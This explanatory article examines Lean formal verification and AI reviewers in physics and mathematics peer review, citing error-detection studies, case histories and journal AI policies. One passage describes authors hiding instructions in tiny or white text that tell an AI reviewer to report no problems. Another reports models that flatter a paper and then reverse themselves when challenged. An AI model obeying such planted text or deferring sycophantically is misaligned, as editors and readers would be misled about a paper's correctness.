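Textbooks are unusually easy to translate. A textbook defines its terms in order, and nearly all its results are true and well known, so a language model has probably seen many versions of each proof. A paper submitted to a journal may use notation from another paper, rely on results that have not been formalized, and claim something false. Even in Nielsen and Chuang's book, which covers a subject with agreed postulates, about a quarter of the items were unsuitable for formalization. The share would be far higher in a journal that also publishes simulations and measurements.

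Koppens suggests that the system could work in any field of physics with a core of formal postulates. That seems plausible for special relativity or classical mechanics, but much published work in those fields depends on approximations that nobody has derived from the postulates.

Authors would also have to take part, because *PaperFormalizer* needs their answer whenever a statement has more than one reasonable reading or a repair would change a main result. In a journal, each question could add days of waiting, so correspondence might cause more of the delay than computing.

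A trial on, say, 100 consecutive theory submissions would replace the guesses in the table with measurements, as long as it also counted the papers the agents could not finish.

### What AI code does to shared libraries

Formalization takes less work when people can reuse what others have done, but a finished proof is not automatically reusable. Buzzard made this point in a blog post, quoted in jlebar's thread, after Anthropic reached his project's goal before he did. He had also promised his funders to add basic objects of modern number theory to Mathlib and to write a document that let people explore the modern proof. Neither was finished, and he doubted that Anthropic would write the document.

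The Fermat code proves theorems of Ribet, Mazur and others only in the special cases that the argument needs, so a mathematician who needs a general version still has to prove it. Anthropic says the code is "not yet in a form Mathlib would accept". It is also more than five times the size of Mathlib, which is far more than volunteers could review. Buzzard nevertheless thinks that such AI-written proofs are now robust enough for others to build on. The code could be unsuitable for Mathlib and still be useful in this way, because another AI agent can search millions of lines for a useful lemma much more easily than a person can.

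Some developers now aim for reuse from the start. Axiom Math presents its Stacks Project code as a library that people and AI agents can import, with each result linked to its passage in the original text. In physics, Physlib requires every definition's physical meaning to be documented, though the lighter review in PhyslibAlpha leaves more of the checking to later users.

Quantum information already has several overlapping Lean libraries, including Lean-QIT, Lean-Quantum, QuantumInfo and the one behind *AxQM*. Where their definitions differ, someone has to prove theorems that link them. AI adds to this work by making it easy to start a new library for each project, but it could also write many of the linking proofs.

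*AxQM* also had to change Mathlib, whose definitions were not general enough to express the inner product on a system made of several quantum registers. The authors edited 24 Mathlib files and built on their own copy. They submitted the change to Mathlib, where it was still under review in September. Until the maintainers accept it, other projects can't easily combine the textbook library with the standard Mathlib. New versions of Lean can also break old code, so someone has to keep updating any library that later papers are supposed to use.

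## Can AI reviewers find errors without formal proof?

Much of the public discussion about AI in peer review is about a simpler method than formalization, in which an editor gives a language model the paper and asks for a list of mistakes. The AI reviewer needs no formal library, can read any kind of paper, and often costs less than a dollar. It finds many real errors, but it also misses some and reports some that don't exist, so someone has to check every item on the list.

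An example from *To Err Is Human*, the December 2025 study by Federico Bianchi and colleagues, shows how such a report differs from a formal counterexample. A 2023 conference paper said that if two matrices are positive semidefinite, so is their product. (A matrix M is positive semidefinite if xᵀMx is never negative, whatever the vector x.) The AI reviewer objected that this is not true in general. A reader who doesn't already know that still has to decide whether to believe the objection. A counterexample removes the doubt:

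A = [[1, 0], [0, 0]], B = [[1, 1], [1, 1]], x = (1, −2)

Both matrices are positive semidefinite, but xᵀABx = −1. Anyone can check this in a minute, and so can Lean.

### How many errors they find

Most measurements come from computer science. Bianchi and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-5 to look for objective mistakes, such as wrong formulas or tables that contradict the text, in 2,500 randomly chosen papers from two machine learning conferences and a journal. A second pass removed likely false alarms. The system flagged an average of 4.7 mistakes per paper and at least one in 99.2% of papers. In 60 of the papers, the researchers checked all 316 flags themselves and confirmed 263, or 83.2%. They judged that 86 of the confirmed mistakes might change a result or mislead a reader.

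At NeurIPS, one of the conferences, the average rose from 3.8 flags per paper in 2021 to 5.9 in 2025. Recent files more often include appendices, which leave more room for mistakes, but the number also rose when the system read only the first ten pages. Some flags are false alarms, and the researchers did not measure whether that share changed over the years.

To estimate how many mistakes a system misses, researchers need papers whose errors they already know. Bianchi and colleagues planted errors in copies of five of their own papers. In *FLAWS*, Xi, Rao and colleagues (2025) set a harder test. They had language models insert errors that would undermine a central claim, then discarded the trivial ones. They asked five models, which could be the same as those that inserted the errors, to list the passages most likely to contain the error. GPT-5 did best.

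In *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool*, Jayaram, Tyler and colleagues (2026) tested their tool, PAT, on errors that human authors had made and that had led to corrections or retractions. PAT divides a paper into segments, uses more computation on the difficult ones, and merges the resulting reports. They compared it with a single request to the same underlying model.

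| Test | AI reviewer | Errors to find | Share found |
|---|---|---|---|
| *To Err Is Human* | GPT-5, two passes | 90 planted, of mixed difficulty | 60% |
| Xi and colleagues | GPT-5, ten guesses per paper | 713 planted, each fatal to a claim | 39.1% |
| Jayaram and colleagues | Gemini 3.1 Pro, one request | 29 real errors in equations or proofs | 55.2% |
| Jayaram and colleagues | PAT with Gemini 3.1 Pro | The same 29 | 89.7% |

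The last two rows suggest that superficial reading causes a good part of the miss rate. *Accelerating Scientific Research with Gemini* (2026) likewise warns that a plain request to "check the proof" often produces a shallow review. The researchers instead told the model to criticize and revise its own review twice. Developers have since released stronger models than any in the table, so current systems probably miss fewer errors.

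However, PAT found 26 of 29 errors, which is compatible with a true detection rate from about 74% to 96%. The errors were also public, so the model may have seen some of the retraction notices in training. The test did not count false alarms, although Jayaram and colleagues explain why these matter. If a model lists ten problems per run and has a one in ten chance of including the critical one, a person would have to read about 100 problems from ten runs, of which about one would be critical.

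Google also offered PAT to authors before the submission deadlines of two conferences, STOC for theoretical computer science and ICML for machine learning. These trials used an older model, Gemini 2.5 Deep Think. Among the 124 STOC authors who answered a survey, 11.6% said PAT had found a significant theoretical error that took over an hour to fix, as did 35.4% of the 733 ICML respondents. Vijay Vazirani, a computer scientist at the University of California, Irvine, repaired a fatal bug in an algorithm just in time. More than 90% of respondents at each conference found the feedback helpful, but only 55.8% at STOC and 64.8% at ICML called it mostly or entirely factual. Authors apparently tolerate many wrong comments when others are valuable. PAT reviewed over 4,700 submissions, so most authors did not answer the survey, and satisfied authors may have been more likely to respond.

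### Tests on physics papers

There is much less evidence for physics. *Reviewing Scientific Papers for Critical Problems With Reasoning LLMs* (2025) tested LLMs on 245 papers that their authors had withdrawn from arXiv, 70 of them in physics, and OpenAI's o3 performed best. Such papers are an imperfect test because, as Xi and colleagues point out, withdrawal notices often don't specify the error. *PaperDoctor* (2026), a newer system for checking drafts in several sciences, reports 70.6% agreement in a trial on 30 unfinished papers.

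In June 2026, the physicist Malinowski tested AI reviewers on two of his own papers. He set up a system that splits a paper into individual claims and tries to verify each one by rederiving it, running a simulation, or reanalyzing the data.

The first paper reported an experiment on correlations in a quantum system. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 found a misprint (π/2 instead of π/4) and two mistakes in the formula for the error bars, which mostly canceled out but still made the uncertainty 30% too small. The model also recomputed the plots from raw data that had been online for nine years, which Malinowski thinks nobody had done before. He called the 30-minute check the best technical review the paper had ever received.

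The second paper was harder, and Malinowski used the stronger Claude Opus 4.8 together with GPT-5.5. Their simulations disagreed with two of his published plots, but the paper was right both times. The models found a bug in one simulation after he asked them to keep looking. The other simulation included too few of the ion's possible states of motion, and they corrected it only after he suggested this. An editor who had received the models' first report might have suspected the paper, and a referee without Malinowski's experience might not have known where to look for the error.

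Shortly before Malinowski published these results, Anthropic released Claude Fable, which reproduced both plots at the first attempt. Given a paper by other physicists and a single instruction, it also listed errors in the equations. After a brief look, he thought all of them were real errors. Three papers and one judge are too few to establish an error rate, but the improvement within this small experiment is a reason not to rely on figures from 2025.

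Google reports a success closer to the Higgs case. Lisa Carbone, a mathematician at Rutgers University, works on the mathematics behind attempts to unite gravity with quantum mechanics. According to Google's February 2026 announcement, *Gemini 3 Deep Think*, she used that system to review a highly technical mathematics paper, and it found a subtle logical flaw that human referees had missed. The model had little existing work in the field to learn from. But the announcement, which promotes a product, does not name the paper or give the number of other flaws the system reported, so outsiders cannot judge how serious the flaw was or how easy it was to pick out from the rest.

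### A flaw that AI reviewers missed

In late 2025 *Physics Letters B* published a paper by Stephen Hsu, a physicist at Michigan State University. Hsu says in *Theoretical Physics with Generative AI* that the paper's main idea came from GPT-5. He used what he calls a "Generate-Verify" protocol, in which one model proposes a step and a second model checks it. He describes using GPT-5, Gemini and Qwen-Max extensively to calculate and to find errors. The paper then passed peer review.

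The paper asks whether quantum mechanics could be slightly nonlinear without violating relativity. Hsu (2025), in *Relativistic Covariance and Nonlinear Quantum Mechanics*, uses a formulation by Sin-Itiro Tomonaga and Julian Schwinger, which assigns a quantum state Ψ to every surface of simultaneous events. Observers in relative motion disagree about which events are simultaneous, so physicists must be able to push the surface forward a little at one point x, then at another point y, or in the opposite order. The change at x follows

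i δΨ/δσ(x) = H(x)Ψ

where H(x) is the energy density and σ is the surface. If no signal can travel between x and y, the order must not matter. In a nonlinear theory, H(x) also depends on Ψ, so a push at y might change it. Hsu derived a condition that takes this into account and concluded that nonlinear theories violate it.

Jonathan Oppenheim, a physicist at University College London, first objected that Nicolas Gisin and Joseph Polchinski had answered the question in 1990, when they showed that nonlinear changes to quantum mechanics allow faster-than-light signals. He later found a more serious problem and updated his blog post, *We are in the era of Science Slop* (2025). *Nonlinear Quantum Mechanics and Artificial Intelligence* (Oppenheim, 2025) explains that the condition tests whether H is local, meaning that it acts at one point at a time, not whether the theory is nonlinear. *Comment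 on "Relativistic covariance and nonlinear quantum mechanics"* (Diósi, 2026) also rejects the central claim.

A simple example supports them. Take

H(x) = H₀(x) + g⟨O(x)⟩O(x)

where H₀ is an ordinary energy density, O is a local quantity such as the strength of a field, ⟨O(x)⟩ is its average in the state Ψ, and g is a number. The average makes the theory nonlinear. A push at y changes ⟨O(x)⟩ in proportion to the average of H(y)O(x) − O(x)H(y). That difference is zero, because local quantities commute when no signal can connect their positions. H(x) therefore stays the same and the order of the pushes doesn't matter. The theory is nonlinear but still meets the condition.

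Hsu replied in the comments under Oppenheim's post that physicists still propose nonlinear theories, including a recent one by David Kaplan and Surjeet Rajendran, and that this theory fails his condition. He wrote that the new conditions are perhaps "more powerful than you think". Kajuri, in *AI's First Physics Paper*, agrees that whether theories like Kaplan and Rajendran's can be ruled out is a valid unsolved problem. Hsu's reply is a reasonable answer to the complaint that the question was old, but it does not answer the objection about locality, since a theory could fail the condition because it is nonlocal.

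Oppenheim also gave the paper to two AI reviewers. Gemini 3.0 praised it as a breakthrough until he mentioned the earlier work, then reversed its assessment. GPT-5.1 detected that the paper contributed nothing new, but neither model detected that the condition tests the wrong property. When he tested a model on a *Nature* paper about gravity and entanglement, it did not find two significant mistakes even after he told it they were there, but it agreed at once when he showed it a published critique. A model that agrees so readily gives an editor little independent evidence, whether it supports or criticizes a paper.

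These models are a year old, and the flaw was hard for people to find too. The referees missed it, and Oppenheim at first wrote that he had no reason to think the paper wrong. Peter Woit is more pessimistic. In his blog post *Theoretical Physics Slop*, he fears that a field which already has trouble recognizing worthless papers will soon receive far more of them.

### False alarms and hidden instructions

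Even a fairly accurate AI reviewer creates a lot of work. If a journal with 1,000 submissions a year got the same results as *To Err Is Human*, it would receive about 4,700 flags, nearly 800 of them false. At 15 minutes per flag, an expert would need almost 1,200 hours to check them all.

The Black Spatula Project is an open effort to find errors in papers with language models. It is named after a paper that led many people to throw out their black plastic kitchen utensils. The paper gave 7,000 times 60 as 42,000 instead of 420,000. *AI Checks Papers for Errors*, by lennxa, quotes a *Nature* report by Elizabeth Gibney that the project's system was wrong about 10% of the time. Experts had to confirm each reported error, and finding enough experts was the bottleneck.

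Some false alarms have mundane causes. In one paper that Bianchi and colleagues checked, the software that converts pages to text dropped a square root, so the AI reviewer flagged a formula that was correct in print. In another, the authors had clearly defined Z as a list of probabilities, but the model seems to have given the letter its usual meaning.

An AI review that flags no errors is weak evidence that a paper is correct. In *When AI Co-Scientists Fail*, a 2025 benchmark, models that read the same papers eight times rarely found the same errors again. Repeated runs therefore find more errors but also add false alarms.

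Authors can also try to influence the result. They might hide an instruction in white or tiny type that tells a language model to report no problems. A human referee would never see it, but a model reads it with the rest of the text and may follow it. Journals can search for hidden text, but authors have subtler options, such as rewording a doubtful step until the same AI reviewer stops objecting to it. Jayaram and colleagues name such gaming as a risk. Persuasive wording has no effect on Lean's kernel, but authors could still exploit bugs like the one behind the false Collatz disproof.

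### Using Lean to settle a flag

Journals can use both methods on the same paper. An AI reviewer can point to a doubtful step, and an AI formalizer can then state just that step in Lean and look for both a proof and a counterexample.

| Result in Lean | What it means for the paper |
|---|---|
| A proof of the step | The step is true, though the authors may need to explain it better |
| A counterexample | The step is false as stated, and a referee should ask what depends on it |
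| Neither | The doubt remains, and a person has to examine it |

Bianchi and colleagues describe a similar case that didn't involve Lean. A 2021 paper claimed that a certain neural network gives different outputs for any two different graphs, as long as its component functions never map different inputs to the same output. The AI reviewer objected to one step of the proof, which left open whether the theorem was false or the proof only needed repair. A human reviewer then showed that the theorem is false by constructing two different graphs that can produce the same output. Each graph has two unconnected nodes, numbered 0 and 2 in one graph and 1 and 3 in the other. One layer of the network can swap 0 with 1 and 2 with 3, and the final step pools the numbers from before and after the swap, so both graphs give the collection 0, 1, 2, 3.

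AI systems can sometimes construct counterexamples as well. PAT constructed one to a claim about Banach spaces that Gemini had accepted when given a single request. If such a counterexample were written in Lean, the editor would not have to trust the model's algebra.

This combination should take much less effort than formalizing the whole paper, because one step usually needs fewer definitions. It also shifts much of the work of rejecting false alarms to computers. But someone still has to compare the formal statement with the printed page. If the software drops a square root and the formalizer copies the faulty formula, Lean may correctly refute a claim that isn't in the paper.

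The combination also can't catch an error that the AI reviewer fails to flag. In the planted-error test of *To Err Is Human*, a third of the mathematical errors went unflagged, so Lean would never have examined them. Anyone formalizing the whole argument would have to deal with every step. But an AI reviewer can question things unsuitable for Lean, such as a simulation with too few states or a plot that does not match its data.

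### How the 2006 error might have fared

This account of how an AI reviewer would have handled the Higgs paper is based on reasoning, not a test. A model asked for a general review might well have approved the paper, since the theorem gives the right answers for both worked examples. A model told to justify every step would have had a better chance of finding the error. "Bounded in every direction, therefore bounded" is a familiar mistake, and the GPT-5 system of Bianchi and colleagues caught a similar one in a 2022 paper, which had swapped a logarithm and an integral. But the system rated that mistake as minor, while the human reviewer considered it substantive, so an editor who read only the system's serious flags would have missed it.

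Numerical checks could have made matters worse. An AI reviewer like Malinowski's might have tested the theorem on thousands of random potentials and would almost certainly have missed the marginal case. The claim could then have been labeled "verified".

The combined method would have suited this error well if the AI reviewer had flagged the step. The claim that condition C implies stability needs only a few definitions to state formally. A formalizer trying to prove it would have got stuck where Tooby-Smith did, and could then have looked for a counterexample in the marginal case. Even without finding one, the system could still have identified the step for the referee to examine.

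Anyone who runs this test now will need a model that was trained before March 2026 and has no web access. The error has been public since then, so any other model could repeat the known answer.

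## What would change if journals used formal checks in peer review?

A referee for a theory paper judges whether the results are correct, new, important, relevant to physics and clearly explained. A formal check could do part of the work of judging correctness and would leave the rest to people.

| Criterion | What a formal check contributes |
|---|---|
| Correctness | Shows that the formal theorems follow from their assumptions |
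| Novelty | Very little, though a search of a formal library may turn up the same theorem |
| Importance | Nothing |
| Physical relevance | A list of assumptions for a physicist to judge |
| Clarity | Exposes missing conditions, but does not make the argument easier to read |

A paper can be correct without being interesting or new. In June 2026 a physics journal published a paper on general relativity by Brandon Yates, a composer with no formal training in physics. According to Retraction Watch's *A composer published a paper on theoretical physics*, Yates backed his formulas with computer algebra, and the referees asked only for small changes to the presentation. A physicist then complained to the journal about Yates's background and suspected that AI had written the paper. Eric Poisson, whose lectures had inspired the work, saw nothing objectionable in it, but called it "a rather straightforward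 exercise" that was not particularly interesting or new. A Lean proof would have given the journal better evidence for the formulas, but it would not have changed Poisson's opinion or settled who wrote the paper.

### A referee who tried to run the proofs

Referees have already reviewed at least one paper close to physics that includes Lean code. *Digital Discovery*, a journal of the Royal Society of Chemistry, published the referees' reports on *Formalizing chemical physics using the Lean theorem prover*, a 2023 paper about gases on surfaces. One of the three referees, Rose Bohrer, joined specifically to review the proofs.

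Bohrer made several attempts to load the code and failed. On her Windows computer, Lean did not recognize `ring_exp`, a command for simplifying algebra with exponents. She suspected poor instructions and not a flaw in the work, but until she could run the code, the most she could say was that the proofs "look like Lean proofs". She asked the authors for:

- the exact commit, meaning the saved version of the code to use
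- the version number of every piece of software it depends on
- the commands to run, and what a successful run looks like
- the operating systems on which they had tested it

She also wanted them to delete a `sorry` from a comment. It had no effect there, but a busy reviewer could mistake it for a missing proof.

The authors sent a revised version 100 days after the original submission. They had rewritten the instructions, had a third party test the installation, and named the Lean version, 3.51.1. Bohrer could then reproduce the results easily. Current Lean projects record most of these details in two small files, so a referee often needs only three commands:

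```
git checkout COMMIT
lake exe cache get
lake build
```

The first selects the saved version, the second downloads a compiled copy of Mathlib, and the third checks the project.

The other referees looked at different things. One thought the mathematics was too simple to need Lean, with the physics and chemistry "baked into" a few formulas, and advised against publication, but changed their mind after the revision. The third persuaded the authors to change "Chemical Theory" in the title to "Chemical Physics" because the paper covered little of what chemists call theory.

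Using Lean did not prevent errors in the article's text. One printed equation had S where it needed S₀, which the authors and referees missed but a reader of the preprint noticed. The authors remark that Lean catches such typos immediately, which is true of the code, but the printed equation was not part of the code. Their revision also described a set with at least two elements as "nonempty", and a referee corrected this to "nontrivial". A journal that accepts Lean files therefore still needs someone to compare them with the article.

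### Referees who ran out of energy

Unlike the proofs in the chemical physics paper, Thomas Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture was too long to check by hand. The conjecture, from 1611, is that no arrangement of equal spheres fills more than π/√18 of space, or about 74%. Hales completed the proof in 1998 with his student Samuel Ferguson. They reduced the problem to several thousand configurations and used a computer to rule them out. The proof came to around 250 pages of text and about three gigabytes of programs, data and results.

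The *Annals of Mathematics* gave Hales's proof to a panel of 12 referees led by Gábor Fejes Tóth, who ran a seminar on it and spent years checking individual parts. In 2003 the panel reported that it was 99% certain the proof was correct but could not certify all the computer calculations. The editor, Robert MacPherson, wrote to Hales that the referees would not be able to certify it later either, because they had "run out of energy". The *Annals* published an article on the proof in 2005, and *Discrete & Computational Geometry* published the full version in 2006.

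Hales responded by starting a project, Flyspeck, to formalize the proof. He expected it to take about 20 years of one person's work. He and his collaborators finished in August 2014, using the proof assistants HOL Light and Isabelle. One family of inequalities alone took about 5,000 processor hours. The final theorem is short. For every packing of spheres of radius 1, there is a number c such that, for every r ≥ 1,

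number of centers within distance r of the origin ≤ πr³/√18 + cr²

The cr² term accounts for spheres near the edge of the region and becomes negligible next to the first term as r grows. A different packing may need a different c, but this doesn't matter because the density of each packing is a separate question. A mathematician can compare this statement with Kepler's in a few minutes, whereas the referees had to trust or rework every program.

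Flyspeck certified the theorem but not the 1998 text. Hales had reorganized the argument along the way, and in 2010 he and his colleagues published a list of errata to the original. The formal proof came nine years after the *Annals* article, so it had no part in the decision to publish. The human referees could follow the ideas but gave up on checking the thousands of cases and calculations. This is the most relevant point for physicists, because physics papers that classify models or expand long formulas present the same difficulty on a smaller scale.

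### What publishers allow now

As of early December 2026, no physics journal seems to have announced that it requests or requires formal proofs. Authors could probably attach Lean files under existing rules on data and code. The American Physical Society (2024), which publishes the *Physical Review* journals, makes authors choose a standard statement about the availability of their data. Those who don't share their data publicly must explain why and provide the data privately to referees and editors on request. A journal could treat Lean code the same way.

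A referee can run attached Lean files without using a language model. The publishers' AI rules matter once a referee wants a model to translate the paper into Lean, or to explain code the referee can't read.

IOP Publishing's policy *Generative AI (including ChatGPT)*, as it stood in January 2026, forbids referees to upload any part of a manuscript, including supplementary files, or to use AI to evaluate its scientific content. They may use AI to correct or translate the language of their reports.

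AIP Publishing's *AI Policy* bars referees and editors from putting a manuscript into an AI tool, including a model that runs on the referee's own computer, unless the publisher provides or authorizes the tool. AIP could therefore authorize a formalization tool, but a referee could not choose one independently. Authors may use AI in their analysis if they name the tool, its version and its purpose in the Methods section, and this would presumably apply to AI-written proofs.

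APS changed its rules most recently. In slides for a May 2026 particle physics conference, Sayre (2026), an editor at *Physical Review D*, described the policy then in force, which allowed AI only for light language editing, and announced a broader one. AcademicJobs dates the new policy to 17 June. According to Knowledgespeak's *American Physical Society updates AI Policy for APS journals*, authors and referees may now use AI for more tasks, including data analysis and scientific reasoning, but they must disclose the tool, their instructions to it and how they verified the output. Referees still may not put confidential review material into unrestricted AI tools.

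The American Astronomical Society's *Guidelines for Use of AI and LLMs in Manuscript Refereeing* already lists reviewing submitted source code as an example of acceptable AI use. The referee must read the whole paper personally, declare the use, and avoid any model that might train on the manuscript.

Confidentiality is the main obstacle in all these rules, and the theoretical computer science conference STOC has removed it for 2027 by making submissions public. STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* gives as one reason that committee members and reviewers can then use language models without breaching confidentiality. Particle theorists already post nearly all their papers as preprints, so a journal in that field could adopt the same rule with little burden on authors.

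STOC's other new rules concern responsibility and understanding. Authors must give their names and may appear on at most five submissions. Everyone may use AI but must disclose substantive use. Each paper needs a 20- to 30-minute video in which an author explains the work, and under STOC's *Author Video Instructions*, reviewers may reject a paper for a poor talk alone. In its *Call for Papers*, STOC asks for proofs that let readers fully verify the main claims. Under the new policies, it does not ask for those proofs in Lean, even though the field's results are far easier to formalize than most physics.

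### Four arrangements

A journal that wanted formal checks could leave them to authors, require them, run them itself or rely on audits after publication. In each case, it would have to decide whether it counts as a failure when the code doesn't run (as happened on Bohrer's computer), when nobody has found a proof, or when someone has found a counterexample.

| | Who does the work | Who confirms that the statements are faithful | What happens after a failure | Who looks after the code |
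|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authors may attach Lean files | Authors | A referee who reads Lean, with a physicist | Authors repair or withdraw the files, and ordinary review continues | Authors, through a public archive |
| Authors must do so for stated theorems | Authors | The same, for every paper with a theorem | Authors correct the theorem or present it as a conjecture | The journal's archive |
| The journal runs its own check | Staff and an AI system | Authors, then a referee | A counterexample goes to the authors, an unresolved step to the referee | The journal |
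| Others audit published papers | Outside researchers or companies | The auditors, then the original authors | The journal publishes a correction or retraction if the error is real | The auditing project |

Optional Lean files are easy to introduce, and the tools exist. *PaperFormalizer* gives an author Lean code in which every declaration links to the statement it formalizes, and a report of the changes to the paper. A referee could use those links to compare the code with the paper's statements. Authors could also register the result with a service like Palomar's *Registry of Lean-verified mathematics*, which runs Lean on a fixed version of the code and publishes the exact statement, the libraries it uses and reviewers' comments. But an author who gets stuck can leave the files out, so an editor could infer almost nothing from their absence. Optional files would have exposed the 2006 Higgs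 error only if Maniatis and his coauthors had chosen to formalize their argument.

Requiring formal proofs of theorems would have stopped that theorem, because no valid proof of it exists. But it would give authors a reason to avoid the word "theorem". The same argument could have appeared as a "criterion for stability", and users would have relied on it just as much. The rule would therefore have to cover any claim that a condition is necessary and sufficient, or that a result holds in all cases, whatever authors call it. It would also need exceptions for results that depend on mathematics missing from the libraries. A milder rule could require only a formal statement, which is much less work than a proof. Authors would still have to commit to an order for "there is" and "for every", and anyone could then look for a proof or a counterexample.

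If the journal did the checking, the process might go like this:

1. An editor picks out submissions with a precise central claim.
2. An AI system that the publisher has authorized drafts the formal statements and definitions.
3. The authors confirm that these mean what the paper means, or correct them.
4. The system looks for both a proof and a counterexample until it reaches a spending limit.
5. A referee receives the result with the paper, including a list of anything unresolved.

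Formal checks would cost about $1,300 per paper at the middle estimate given earlier. Physicists would have to accept that an unresolved check does not count against a paper, or the journal would penalize subjects with small libraries of formalized results. For the 2026 STOC conference, the organizers offered authors optional AI feedback and promised not to store the paper or use it for anything else. A journal could offer formal checks on similar terms, so that authors could fix mistakes before a referee saw them.

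Formal audits of published papers need no change to refereeing, and one exposed the Higgs error twenty years after publication. Far larger audits are now possible. Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind formalizes thousands of scientific papers with AI* reports that DeepMind's collection of formalized papers spans 42 repositories. Journals already have a procedure for handling the errors that audits find. AIP Publishing's *Ethics for Editors and Reviewers* states that an editor who receives convincing evidence that a paper's conclusions are wrong should promote a correction or retraction.

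An AI audit of preprints gives some idea of how much such work might find. In Proofs and Prompts' *AI reviews are the new normal* (2026), Tim Gehrunger, a mathematician at ETH Zurich, compares 656 papers from before August 2026 with 137 from August and September. The share with a major problem, meaning a central claim needs reworking, fell from 5.95% to 1.46%, and the share with no counterexample rose from 36% to 61%. Gehrunger reports that many colleagues now run their drafts through an AI model before posting them. That would explain the change, although 1.46% is only two papers. If that is the reason, auditors will find more problems in the older literature than in new preprints.

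In all four arrangements, someone has to keep the code, but a journal doesn't need to keep it up to date. Liehr and colleagues distinguish between verifying a single result and building a reusable library. To show that a result passed, a journal needs only a frozen copy and a record of the software versions, though someone may have to update the code if a bug turns up in the old kernel. A library requires much more. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (2026), Avigad, Buzzard and five other Lean experts favor large-scale formalization in principle but warn that a hasty effort would be more likely to do "lasting damage" than merely waste resources. Journals would be making that mistake if they collected thousands of incompatible definitions and treated them as a library.

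### Objections

Some authors lack the skill or the money to formalize their work. Skill is now a smaller problem than money and access, because with guides like *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026), any mathematician with a subscription to a leading AI model can do the work. In a post collected by Planet Musings (2026), the physicist Matt Strassler complains that some scientists get access to AI tools and companies through personal connections, which divides physicists into "haves and have-nots". Scientific American reported on guidelines from June 2026 that call for a level playing field between universities and companies, and *Shaping the Future of Mathematics in the Age of AI* (Commelin, Jamnik and colleagues, 2026) recommends building infrastructure with academic needs in mind. Some funding has followed, including a $15 million Simons Foundation effort for mathematicians,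 to which Anthropic and OpenAI contribute money, tools and computing (Torres, 2026, *No. 031*).

This is a strong objection to requiring formal proofs from authors, but a weak one if the journal pays for the check. Formal proofs could even help outsiders such as Yates, a composer. An editor at the journal that published his paper called his lack of affiliation and background "clearly suspicious", but Lean's kernel checks a proof the same way regardless of who wrote it.

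Formal checks could also push physicists toward work that is easy to formalize. A student who needs publications might choose a classification problem over an approximation whose error nobody can bound, and an editor might come to see a paper without Lean code as second-rate. It is mildly reassuring that one referee of the chemical physics paper was unimpressed by verified derivations that seemed too simple, but that was in 2023, when Lean code was a curiosity. A journal could reduce the risk by requiring formal checks for certain claims rather than for whole types of paper. Its editors would still have to avoid using the checks as a shortcut when comparing papers.

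Readers may trust a checked paper too much, since its text can still contain mistakes like the missing subscript in the chemical physics paper. A label such as "verified" invites that trust. A more useful label would name the theorems that Lean checked, link to their formal statements, and identify who compared those statements with the text. It should also indicate whether AI wrote the definitions. Kretschmer (2026) argues in *On AI Disclosures* that journals and conferences should urgently require detailed accounts of AI use, and the label would be a natural place for one.

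A more serious worry is that people will stop understanding the results they publish. *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics*, recommendations that drew on more than 600 replies from mathematicians, describes the traditional norm that authors should understand their argument, have verified it themselves and take full responsibility for it. With a Lean proof, an author can be sure of a theorem without understanding why it is true. Referees also lose a chance to learn new methods, which people often do by working through someone else's proof. Strassler finds most of the papers that OpenAI released in October long, technical and extremely difficult to read, and thinks they "seem pretty useless" even if they are correct.

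STOC's video is a sensible response because it tests understanding separately from correctness. A physics journal could ask for a similar recording or a short interview. This would take referees' time, but a formal check would free some of the time they now spend on algebra.

Formal checks could also slow publication. If the *Annals* had waited for Flyspeck, the Kepler proof would have appeared in 2014 instead of 2005. AI has made such delays much shorter. A journal can also run its check while the referees read the paper, and set a deadline after which the paper goes ahead even if the check is unfinished. Audits after publication cause no delay, but other people may build on a false result before an audit finds the error.

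### More papers than referees can read

Current refereeing has problems too, and they are growing. STOC received about 800 submissions in each of the previous two years. Its committee expected 1,200 to 1,600 for 2027 and got 1,665, despite the limit of five per author. According to the committee's explanation of its policies, submissions also grew by 50% and 66% at two other theory conferences, and rose from 20,000 to 60,000 in a year at the machine learning conference ICLR. ICLR now allows 20 papers per author, but only one from authors who have never published at a major conference in the field. Such a cap also excludes people, regardless of whether their work is correct.

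These figures come from computer science, but Strassler expects the same in mathematically oriented physics. He imagines tens of thousands of long AI-written papers a month, far more than experts could verify or condense for other readers. An anonymous tenure-track mathematician, whose essay also appears in Planet Musings, has solved so many open problems with AI that they could release ten papers in a semester. They think releasing that many would be clearly wrong, and they do not want to referee a proportionate number either. They propose abolishing journals and giving credit for explaining results to other people in workshops.

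Formal checks would help with one part of this flood. An editor could ask for Lean code with any AI-written theorem and return the submission if the code did not compile, with almost no work for referees. Someone who used AI to find a proof could usually afford to have AI formalize it too, so the objection about skill and money applies less to them than to a physicist who works by hand.

But formal checks would do little against papers that are correct but pointless. Dolores-Cuenca (2026), in *A new type of paper mill*, notes that paper mills, which sell fake research, already account for at least 2% of submissions across the sciences. He describes how a mill might generate mathematical questions in bulk, pass them to AI systems, and keep the few that the systems solve. The resulting papers would contain true theorems, and the mill could supply Lean proofs of all of them. Referees would still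 have to decide which papers deserved attention.
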